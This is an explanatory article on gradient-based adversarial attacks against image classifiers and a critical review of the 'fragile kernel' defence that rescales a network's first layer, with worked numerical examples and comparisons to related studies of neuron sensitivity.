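# Defences that spread an adversarial attack across a whole layer

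## What is a gradient-based attack, and what would it mean for it to concentrate on a few units?

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small change to an input, meant to make the network give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a network that had classified the photograph correctly now puts it in another class. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker finds the change by computing how the network's error responds to each input value. Researchers have proposed many defences, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its survey of the field that many recent ones failed against stronger attacks.

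One family of defences assumes that an attack works mainly through a few sensitive units (artificial neurons) in a layer of the network. If the defender changes the layer's weights so that no unit or direction dominates, the attacker should have to disturb the whole layer to get the same effect, which should make the network harder to fool. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022), by Pravin and co-authors, describes the aim as a layer in which an adversary "is forced to distribute the attack strength throughout the layer". This idea raises three questions: whether attacks do concentrate on a few units, whether evening out the layer helps, and whether any gain remains when the attacker knows what the defender did. The word "concentrate" also has at least four meanings here.

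### Classifiers, layers and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, here always between 0 and 1, and returns a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers.

A network passes its input through layers of units to produce an answer. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small block, the kernel, which slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of numbers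 is called a channel. Here, "unit" means either a single neuron or a kernel together with its channel.

The loss measures how wrong the network is on one image. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 numbers, one for each input value, which measure how fast the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation computes both gradients efficiently.

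### The attacker's problem

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

that is, to raise the loss as far as possible while the size of the perturbation stays within a budget $\epsilon$. "Size" needs a norm, and three are common. An L-infinity budget limits the largest change to any single value, an L2 budget limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and an L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. A perturbation of (0.1, −0.1) to two input values measures 0.1 in L-infinity, 0.14 in L2 and 0.2 in L1.

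The norm does more than set a scale. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that for a small budget in the norm $L_p$ the best attack raises the loss by about

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1,$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient. Under an L-infinity budget the attacker gains the sum of all the gradient's absolute values, and collects it by changing every input value by the full $\epsilon$. An L2 budget favours a change proportional to the gradient. Under an L1 budget the gain depends only on the largest entry of the gradient, so the attacker puts everything on that one input value until it reaches the end of its range. How concentrated the perturbation is at the input therefore depends heavily on the budget, before any property of a layer comes in.

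Budgets in different norms are also hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, about 0.031. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that much gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Robustness figures under these two budgets therefore measure resistance to attacks of quite different strength.

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, while a black-box attacker has little or none and may only be able to send queries and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. A white-box attacker can compute the exact gradient. Other attackers can estimate it from many queries, or build the perturbation on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. An adaptive attack is a white-box attack designed against the particular defence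 in place.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

Every input value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this made one of the tested networks misclassify 89.4% of the images.

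In their explanation, such small changes work because they add up. A unit with 3,072 inputs might have weights of about 0.018 (one over the square root of 3,072, a typical size at the start of training). If every input moves by 0.031 in whichever direction increases the unit's sum, the sum rises by about 1.7. If the inputs move as far in random directions, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the effect to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to the square root of that number, because designers give smaller weights to units with more inputs.

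The explanation treats the network as roughly linear around the image, and this is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions. So the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to the loss a full step away, which is a good reason to take smaller steps and recompute. Projected gradient descent, PGD, does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Against an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

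1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every input value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back: wherever a value now lies more than $\epsilon$ from its original, return it to that distance, and keep every value within the valid range.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

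Both methods need a gradient that helps them find adversarial inputs. Some defences spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and earlier work call this gradient masking.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, so it depends on which attack is used. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images. Within a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by about ten points.

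They had defended that network with adversarial training: at each training step, run the attack on the current network and train on the attacked images with their correct labels. Formally, the weights $\theta$ minimise the average of the worst-case loss,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version with FGSM as the inner attack, and the error of their MNIST network on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM images overfitted to them and showed no robustness to PGD.

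Adversarial training is still the defence that others need to outperform. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models published up to 2024. Their robust accuracies were measured under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones; the averages for the collection are 87.5% and 53.4%. The models' clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

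### Singular values

Leave out the constants and the non-linear function, and a layer is a matrix with one row of weights per unit. Take a layer with two inputs and two units:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input change (1, 1) produces the output change (3, 3), which is three times as long. The input change (1, −1) comes out unchanged. These stretch factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values of $W$. Any 2-by-2 matrix has two perpendicular input directions like these, one that it stretches the most and one that it stretches the least, and larger matrices have more. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 can move this layer's output by 0.3 along the sensitive direction, (1, 1), but by only 0.1 along (1, −1).

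The two units have weights of the same size, $\sqrt{5}$, so a layer can be even across its units and still be three times as sensitive in one direction as in another. A defence can therefore prevent any one unit from dominating while one direction still does.

### One perturbation through four units

The next example uses invented numbers and a slightly larger layer, with two inputs, four ReLU units (A to D) and two classes. The margin is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one, and the network is correct while the margin is positive. It equals a weighted sum of the four unit outputs plus a constant, and on the clean image it is 0.7. All four units stay above zero throughout, so the arithmetic is exact.

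The attacker needs the gradient of the margin with respect to the inputs. For the first input, this is 5 × (−1.2) + 4 × (−0.1) + 1 × (−2) + (−2) × 0.5 = −9.4. The same sum for the second input gives +0.6. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 therefore raises the first input and lowers the second, each by 0.1.

| Unit | Weights on the two inputs | Size of weights (L2) | Change in output | Share of total change | Weight in the margin | Effect on the margin |
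|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4 | 6.4 | +0.1 | 6% | −1.2 | −0.12 |
| B | 4, −4 | 5.7 | +0.8 | 50% | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| C | 1, −2 | 2.2 | +0.3 | 19% | −2.0 | −0.60 |
| D | −2, 2 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 25% | +0.5 | −0.20 |

The absolute changes in the units add up to 1.6, and unit B accounts for half of that. The margin drops by 1.0, from 0.7 to −0.3, so the network now gives the wrong answer. The formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, applied here to the margin, gives the same drop, 0.1 × (9.4 + 0.6) = 1.0.

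### Four things that "concentration" can mean

Where this attack concentrated depends on what is measured. The first input holds 94% of the input gradient, but the perturbation was the same size on both inputs because FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. Among the units, B's output changed the most. Unit A has the largest weights, but its output hardly changed because its two weights have the same sign and the effects of the two input changes nearly cancelled. Unit C did the most to flip the decision, accounting for 60% of the lost margin.

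Unit B changed the most but had the least effect on the margin. Suppose a defender halves B's input weights and adjusts the constants so that the clean margin stays at 0.7. The total change in the layer falls by a quarter, and B's share of it drops from 50% to 33%. By that measure the layer is more even, but the attack still takes the margin to −0.26, compared with −0.30 before, and the network is still wrong.

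These rankings also depend on how the attacker is constrained. If the attacker has an L1 budget of 0.2, which allows the same total input change as before, the best attack changes only the first input. Unit A then changes the most (by 1.0, or 42% of the layer's total change) and accounts for 64% of a margin loss of 1.88.

A share on the largest unit is a crude measure, since it ignores how the rest is distributed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, use a finer one for perturbations at the input, the effective support:

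$$S_{\mathrm{eff}}(\delta) = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 when the whole total comes from one value and $n$ when $n$ values share it equally. For the four unit changes in the table, it is 1.6² / 0.90, or about 2.8 units out of four.

At the input, attackers need less concentration than the L1 arithmetic suggests. Shirian and colleagues added a limit on the change to any single value to three existing L1 attacks. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, limits of at most 32/255 kept a median 97% of the original success rate, while the median effective support nearly tripled. Results for adversarially trained models were more mixed. Where the perturbation falls still matters. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) describes a method that shifts a fixed budget towards the image locations where the network is most sensitive. On CIFAR-10,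 increasing the share that fell on the most important tenth of locations from 11% to 28% raised the attack's success rate from 10.2% to 20.6%. The two results are compatible, since an attacker under a limit can still choose which values to change and in which direction. Both concern only pixels, and as the table shows, an even perturbation at the input can affect the hidden units very unevenly.

The idea of spreading an attack uses several of these senses. Pravin and co-authors measure how much each kernel's output changes under attack, rescale the kernels' weights as a remedy, and aim to protect the final decision. In the four-unit layer, the first of these criteria picks out B, the second A and the third C.

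## How does the fragile-neuron defence reshape a layer?

In *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, Pravin and co-authors choose which kernels to protect by measuring how much accuracy the network loses without them. After training, their defence shrinks some kernels of the first convolutional layer, enlarges the others and leaves all later layers unchanged. They picked the first layer because every later layer builds on its output.

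The researchers assume that training distributes information unevenly among the units of a layer. FGSM uses the network's own weights to compute its perturbation, so they expect it to disturb the influential units most, even when the budget is small. The defence is meant to make those units harder to disturb. All their networks are ResNets, a common type of image classifier in which shortcut connections carry the input of a block of layers past the block.

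### Sorting the kernels

To find the influential kernels, the authors set the weights of one kernel $k$ to zero, measure the network's accuracy $A_k$, and restore the weights before testing the next kernel. If $\bar{A}$ is the average of these accuracies, kernel $k$ is fragile when $A_k < \bar{A}$ and null when $A_k > \bar{A}$.

Both names overstate what the rule measures. Because the cut-off is an average, any layer whose kernels differ at all in their effect on accuracy will contain some of each kind. Suppose a layer has four kernels, and removing them in turn leaves accuracies of 75.8%, 75.9%, 76.1% and 76.2%. The average is 76%, so the first two kernels count as fragile, although the network barely needs any one of the four. In another layer the accuracies are 60%, 76%, 76% and 76%. The average is 72%, so only the first kernel counts as fragile, although the network depends on it heavily.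 The number of fragile kernels is therefore a poor guide to how much a layer relies on a few of its kernels.

On CIFAR-10, the authors count more fragile kernels as they move from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 (the numbers are layer counts). They attribute the increase to larger networks learning the important features faster. But the count would also rise if influence were spread more evenly in the larger networks, because more kernels would then fall slightly below the average.

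The differences between kernels can be small. For a ResNet-50 after 10 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the plotted accuracies range from roughly 74% to 77%. When the test was repeated at several points between 10 and 100 epochs, some kernels were fragile throughout and others only at particular points.

### Capping the null kernels

The authors suspect that noise in the weights of the null kernels keeps those kernels from contributing more. To remove it, they write each null kernel as a row of numbers and stack the rows into a matrix $K$. They compute the singular values of $K$, cut every value above a limit $\tau$ down to $\tau$, and put the matrix back together:

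$$K = U\Sigma V^{T}, \qquad \tilde\sigma_i = \min(\sigma_i, \tau), \qquad \tilde K = U\tilde\Sigma V^{T}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_i$, and $U$ and $V$ hold the output and input directions that belong to them. For $m$ kernels with $n$ weights each, the limit is

$$\tau = \lambda(\beta)\sqrt{n s}, \qquad \beta = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \lambda(\beta)=\sqrt{2(\beta+1)+\frac{8\beta}{(\beta+1)+\sqrt{\beta^2+14\beta+1}}},$$

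where $s$ is the noise level. The authors search for a suitable $s$ by trial and settle on 0.015.

The formula for $\lambda$ comes from Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*. They consider a matrix $Y = X + sZ$, where $X$ is a signal with only a few non-zero singular values and $Z$ is random noise, which adds many small ones. To remove the noise, they use hard thresholding, which keeps every singular value above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. For large square matrices, the best $\lambda$ is $4/\sqrt{3}$, about 2.31. In the same units, noise alone produces singular values up to about 2, and they prove that the common practice of setting the threshold close to 2 is a bad choice.

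The cap does almost the reverse. It leaves the small singular values, which are mostly noise, and cuts the large ones, which are mostly signal. The two-unit layer from the previous section, with singular values 3 and 1, makes the difference easy to see. With a threshold of 2,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{hard threshold}}\; \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{cap}}\; \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

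After hard thresholding, the singular values are 3 and 0, so the layer responds in only one direction. After the cap they are 2 and 1, which is more even than before. Pravin and co-authors say they want to recover a simpler matrix from noisy data, which fits hard thresholding, but their formula is a cap. The cap is better suited to a defence that is supposed to even out a layer, but it is unrelated to the result they borrow from Gavish and Donoho, which gives no reason to put a cap at this particular $\tau$.

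The printed formula also differs from the original in putting the noise level $s$ inside the square root. Gavish and Donoho put it outside, so that $\tau = \lambda\sqrt{n}\,s$. For 40 null kernels with 49 weights each, as for 7-by-7 kernels on a greyscale image, $\lambda$ is 2.20. With $s = 0.015$, the original formula gives a threshold of 0.23 and the printed one gives 1.89. The change could be a misprint, but anyone rebuilding the defence has to choose between the two, and the printed formula's threshold, which is eight times higher, may be too high to cut anything.

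### Enlarging the fragile kernels

The last step multiplies all weights of the fragile kernels by

$$\alpha = 1 + \|K - \tilde K\|_2,$$

that is, by one plus the size of what the cap took away from the null kernels. For a matrix, this norm usually means the largest singular value. In the two-unit example the cap lowers the top singular value from 3 to 2, so the norm is 1 and $\alpha$ is 2. If the cap cuts nothing, $\alpha$ is 1 and the network stays as it was. The authors want the enlargement to preserve the relative size of the layer's features, and they expect an attacker to need a larger perturbation to move an enlarged kernel.

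Pravin's doctoral thesis, *Fragility, Robustness, and Antifragility in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), includes the same defence with some differences. Pravin writes that the enlargement equals the reduction, so that the layer keeps its overall magnitude, but the two amounts are equal only when the fragile kernels together have a norm of 1. If their norm is 5 and the cap removes 0.2, $\alpha$ is 1.2 and the fragile kernels grow by 1.0.

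The formula for $\alpha$ in the thesis is different too. It subtracts the capped null matrix from the fragile matrix, which is possible only if both sets contain the same number of kernels. In the chapter overview, Pravin proposes the opposite treatment, amplifying the non-fragile kernels (his new name for the null ones) and leaving the fragile ones unchanged. But the detailed method a few pages later amplifies the fragile ones again. The scaling is the core of the defence, and it is not entirely clear which set of kernels it should amplify.

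### Does the rescaling spread a perturbation?

A layer with one input and two kernels is enough to check the arithmetic. The fragile kernel has a single weight of 3, and the null kernel has a single weight of 1. The input is 0.5, and the attacker adds 0.1. Capping the null kernel's weight at 0.8 removes 0.2, so $\alpha$ is 1.2.

| Kernel | Weight | Output | Change under attack | Share of total change | Output divided by change |
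|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, before | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 75% | 5 |
| Null, before | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 25% | 5 |
| Fragile, after | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 82% | 5 |
| Null, after | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 18% | 5 |

The defence has made the layer less even. The fragile kernel's share of the change rises from 75% to 82%, and the total change grows from 0.40 to 0.44. The same perturbation of 0.1 now changes the fragile kernel's output more, so the attacker does not need a larger one. Relative to the kernel's normal output, the change is exactly the same as before, because scaling a weight scales the signal and the perturbation equally.

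The result depends on which kernel is larger. If the fragile kernel has weight 1 and the null kernel has weight 3, capped at 2.8, then $\alpha$ is again 1.2, but the fragile kernel's share rises from 25% to 30% and the layer becomes more even. So the example shows only that the recipe does not guarantee spreading. Real kernels combine many inputs, and FGSM may pick different signs once the weights have changed. However, the paper's main finding is that fragile kernels already change more than null ones in most images, and in that case amplification makes the layer less even.

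### Batch normalisation after the layer

In a standard ResNet, the first convolution feeds into a batch normalisation step, which rescales each channel separately. It turns a value $z$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{v+c}} + b,$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the channel, $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the network uses stored averages from training, as Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, explain in their follow-up to the defence.

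If the defender multiplies a kernel by 1.2 and keeps the stored statistics, the scaling carries through the normalisation. Suppose a channel has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 0$. A perturbation that moved the normalised output by 0.6 now moves it by 0.72. The average output also shifts from 0 to 0.6 for every image, attacked or not. The later layers were not trained on such values, so the edit could well reduce clean accuracy.

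If the defender instead runs some images through the edited network and re-estimates the statistics, the new mean and standard deviation are both 1.2 times the old ones, and the scaling cancels (apart from the effect of $c$). The network then gives the same answers and has the same gradients as before the amplification. The cap does not cancel this way, because it also changes the relative sizes of the weights within a kernel. Pravin and co-authors do not discuss batch normalisation in the original defence, so it is unclear whether the amplification had any effect.

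### Counting which kernels an attack disturbs

To test whether attacks really single out the fragile kernels, Pravin and co-authors count images. For each test image $x$ and each perturbation budget, their targeting algorithm works like this:

1. Compute the attacked image $x'$ with FGSM.
2. Run both $x$ and $x'$ through the first layer.
3. For each kernel $k$, compute $d_k = \|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|_2$, where $z_k$ is the kernel's whole output channel.
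4. Average $d_k$ over the fragile kernels, and separately over the null kernels.
5. If the fragile average is larger, count the image as an attack on the fragile kernels.

The outcome is a percentage of images for each budget.

The attack works well on the original networks. A ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 classifies 75.87% of clean images correctly, and FGSM with a budget of 0.01 lowers this to 58.88%. On MNIST, a similar drop, from 99.42% to 79.4%, requires a budget of 0.34. The authors relate the difference in budget to the complexity of the images, which they rate at 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and 0.11 for MNIST on a published scale. The CIFAR-10 network is rather weak, with lower accuracy on clean images than the average adversarially trained model in Bunzel's collection.

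The main result is that fragile kernels make up 37% of the layer, yet they change more on average than null kernels in about 89% of the images. It is unclear which network this describes, because the results section attributes the figures to a ResNet-50 trained for 10 epochs on MNIST, but the conclusion attributes them to one trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. The thesis repeats both versions. The results section also defines the change as the distance between the original and the reshaped layer, whereas the algorithm compares clean and attacked images.

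The contrast between 37% and 89% is less striking than it looks, because the algorithm compares averages and the size of the fragile group doesn't affect the count. If both groups had the same typical sensitivity and chance decided each image, the count would be around 50%. The count also ignores the size of the difference. Fragile kernels would score 89% whether they changed 1% more than null kernels in those images or ten times as much.

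A more basic problem is that the size of the weights could explain the whole result. A kernel with larger weights changes more under almost any perturbation, including random noise, and the network plausibly loses more accuracy without it. If so, the count would also be high for random noise and would not depend on how an attacker picks a perturbation. Running the algorithm again with random perturbations of the same size would test this, but neither the original paper nor the corresponding thesis chapter includes this control.

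The dependence on the budget is also odd. Before the ReLU, the first layer is linear, so doubling the perturbation doubles the change in every kernel's output. FGSM computes its gradient at the clean image, so for a given image it uses the same signs at every budget. The comparison between fragile and null kernels should therefore not depend on the budget, but the authors report that the count goes up for strongly perturbed images. Clipping pixel values to their valid range could explain the increase. The axis of their plot is marked from 0.01 to 10, and if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, clipping after the largest perturbations sets every value to 0 or 1. Measuring after the ReLU could produce the same pattern.

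The authors see a link between even counts and robustness. At small budgets, the CIFAR-10 network had a more even count and was more accurate under attack after 100 epochs than after 10. But this compares stages in the training of one kind of network, and accuracy on clean images also rose. Longer training could have made the count more even and the network more robust without either change causing the other.

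### What happened after reshaping

Pravin and co-authors applied the defence to a ResNet-50 trained on MNIST for 10 epochs. They report that the attack fell mainly on the fragile kernels in a smaller share of images than with the original network. They show this as a curve but don't give a number for the reduction.

For a fixed perturbation, amplification tends to raise the count, because it multiplies the change in every fragile kernel by $\alpha$, while the cap can never increase the total squared change of the null kernels. The count could still fall if the cap shares the remaining change more evenly among the null kernels, which can raise their average distance even as the total squared change shrinks. It could also fall if FGSM chooses different signs for the reshaped network, or if clipping interferes. Only the change in FGSM's signs would mean that the defence had redirected the attack.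 Running the original perturbations through the reshaped layer would help to distinguish these explanations.

In any case, a lower count is not yet robustness. The authors themselves define the reshaped weights as more robust if the network gives the correct class a higher probability on an attacked image:

$$P(\hat y = y \mid x', \theta') > P(\hat y = y \mid x', \theta),$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after reshaping. They then never report this probability, or any accuracy for the reshaped network, on clean or attacked images. The same goes for the chapter in the thesis. Their conclusion that the method improves robustness therefore rests on the count alone. As the four-unit example showed, a network with a more even layer can still give the wrong answer.

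The definition uses the same attacked image $x'$ for both sets of weights, but an attacker with access to the reshaped network would compute a new one. All the experiments on the defence use FGSM. None uses an iterative attack such as PGD or an adaptive attack that takes the reshaping into account, so it is unknown whether the defence would withstand either.

### Synaptic filtering

In a 2024 follow-up in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Pravin and colleagues drop both the cap and the amplification and look for sensitive parts in the whole network. They now remove individual weights, in a procedure they call synaptic filtering. One filter removes weights from the most negative upwards until none are left. A second removes them from the most positive downwards. A third removes only the weights in a narrow band of values and moves this band along the range. Each filter takes 25 steps,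 either in a single layer or across the network, and the researchers measure accuracy after every step.

They compare this accuracy with a simple baseline, in which accuracy falls in proportion to the number of weights removed. Write $a_0$ for the accuracy of the intact network, $a_i$ for the accuracy after step $i$, $f_i$ for the fraction of weights missing at that step and $\Delta$ for the step size, 0.04. The score is

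$$r = \sum_i \Big(\frac{a_i}{a_0} - (1-f_i)\Big)\Delta.$$

Weights are fragile if their score is negative, robust if it is near zero and antifragile if it is positive. So "fragile" means something different here than it did for kernels.

"Antifragile" is a misleading label here. The word comes from Taleb and Douady, who use it for systems that get better under stress, but a positive score only indicates that the layer has weights to spare. For example, if a layer loses half its weights and the network keeps 90% of its accuracy, this step adds to the score because 0.9 is more than 0.5, even though the network has got worse.

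The authors compute the score once on clean images and once on images attacked with FGSM. They choose the budget for each network and dataset so that the attack halves the accuracy. A third score takes the difference,

$$r_\epsilon = \sum_i \Big(\frac{b_i}{b_0} - \frac{a_i}{a_0}\Big)\Delta,$$

where $b_i$ is the accuracy on attacked images. According to this formula, a negative value means that removing weights does more damage on attacked images than on clean ones, relative to where each started. In the text, the authors give the opposite interpretation.

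They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two smaller networks, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each result is an average over three networks with different random starting weights. The first convolutional layer and the final layer were fragile for every network and dataset, with and without an attack. This gives some support to the earlier choice of the first layer, but it does not show whether particular kernels within that layer matter more.

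A layer can score as antifragile just because of where it sits in the network. In the follow-up, removing every weight from certain layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lowered the accuracy only slightly. The authors credit batch normalisation, which still produces an output from its stored statistics when the layer before it delivers only zeros. But that output is the same for every image, so it cannot help the network tell the classes apart. A shortcut bypasses two of the three layers in their illustration, and the third sits on a shortcut that runs parallel to the main path. The information about the image therefore probably takes the other path.

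Batch normalisation also complicates the older test, in which the authors switched off one kernel at a time. Setting a first-layer kernel to zero replaces its channel with a constant, which can be far from the values the next layer normally receives. Some of the accuracy loss that marks a kernel as fragile may come from this shift rather than from the missing information.

### Selective retraining

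The scores lead to a new defence, selective backpropagation, which freezes the layers with a negative difference score during training and updates only the others. Chapter 3 of the thesis already outlines a similar idea for kernels, without results. Unlike the first defence, selective backpropagation does not aim to make a layer even, so it is not a spreading defence in the sense used here. It also leaves the sensitive parts as they are instead of amplifying them.

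The confusion about the sign matters here because someone following the authors' definition and someone following their formula would freeze opposite layers. The authors define fragile weights as those whose removal hurts accuracy on clean images more than on attacked ones. By their formula, such weights have a positive difference score, but they freeze the layers with a negative score. They also say that fragile weights are important for accuracy on attacked images, which fits the formula but contradicts the definition.

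On all three datasets, a ResNet-18 with selective retraining did better under FGSM than one trained normally on clean images, though the gain was smallest on MNIST. Pravin and colleagues plot the gains but give no numbers for them in the text. They used only one attack, FGSM, both to choose the layers and to test the result. Their baseline of ordinary training is also much easier to beat than adversarial training.

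In his thesis, Pravin also applied selective retraining to a network that examines noisy heart recordings and picks one of two filters to clean them up. He made the data by adding artificial noise to recordings from a public database. Accuracy without an attack rose from 92.8% to 96.3% (96.4% in his summary), or about 41 more correct answers on a test set of 1,181 signals. He reports gains under both FGSM and PGD, again only as curves. Results were similar for a second network, which recognises physical exercises from radar signals, though the recordings came from just two people. In both cases he selected the layers using FGSM alone, so PGD was a new attack for these networks. The PGD results are therefore better evidence than the FGSM results, but only for freezing layers, not for the cap or the amplification.

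*Fragility, robustness, and antifragility in deep neural networks* (Ojha, 2024), the slides for a March 2024 talk, presents the two projects together. Ojha repeats that attacks target fragile kernels more than others. He claims better accuracy on clean images from selective retraining only for some networks and datasets, which is more cautious than the thesis title might suggest. The slides cover the removal test, the targeting algorithm and selective retraining, but not the cap or the amplification.

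## Do attacks in fact act through a few units?

Pravin and co-authors found that fragile kernels change more than null ones in 89% of attacked images, but this does not show that the attack works through them. Between 2019 and 2023, several other groups measured what attacks do to individual units, mostly with PGD and in deeper layers. Their results look contradictory at first, because some found that a few units stand out, while others found that attacks activate channels more evenly than ordinary images do. They all studied convolutional networks, so the results may not apply to vision transformers, newer classifiers that divide an image into patches and compare them.

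### Units whose output changes the most

The most direct measurement comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. They define the sensitivity $\sigma$ of a unit as the average absolute change in its output over $N$ images,

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{NP}\sum_{i}\sum_{p}\big|a_p(x'_i)-a_p(x_i)\big|,$$

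where $a_p$ is the unit's output at position $p$ of its channel, $P$ is the number of positions, and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the clean and attacked versions of image $i$. In most of their experiments, the "sensitive" units are the top tenth of a layer. They used VGG-16, an older type of convolutional network without shortcuts, on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

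One test of whether sensitive units also cause the wrong answer used a version of PGD that aims for one particular wrong class. In the last hidden layer, a unit's contribution to that class is its output on the attacked image times its weight in the class score. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between sensitivity and contribution averaged 0.43 over the ten classes, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The link is therefore fairly loose, and some of it could arise because units with generally large outputs tend to both change more and contribute more.

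The researchers also compared the top 20 units in the two rankings, using a similarity score based on edit distance, and got an average of 0.554. This result is hard to interpret. By the formula they print, two lists of 20 with no unit in common score 0.5, so 0.554 would mean almost no overlap. But they also report a score of 0.46, which the formula cannot produce, so they presumably calculated something else.

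In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the sensitive units in one network by a factor below 1, and did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other units in a second network. At a factor of 0.95, both networks were about equally accurate on clean images, but the one with damped sensitive units did better under attack. At about 0.7, that network's accuracy had collapsed even on clean images, while the other could still classify them. The network evidently relies heavily on the sensitive units to classify clean images, so it is difficult to protect it by weakening them.

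The sensitive units near the output depended on which wrong class the attacker aimed for, while those near the input were largely the same for all ten target classes. The paper concludes that different attacks exploit the same flaws in the early layers. But the same result would appear if some early kernels responded strongly to any change in the image. The distinction matters for the defence of Pravin and co-authors, which reshapes only the first layer.

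Zhang and colleagues then built a defence that adds a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty grows with the change in the sensitive units of the later layers. They tried the same penalty on other sets of units, with these results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Units under the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 85.1% | 37.4% |
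| A random tenth | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| The most sensitive tenth | 86.0% | 39.6% |

The choice of units clearly made a difference, which is some of the best evidence for the premise. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty is larger for units that change more, so the variants also differ in how strongly they constrain the network. The gain over adversarial training is just 2.2 points against ten-step PGD. The gains are similar, at 1.5 and 1.9 points, against two black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients.

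### Does less change mean more robustness?

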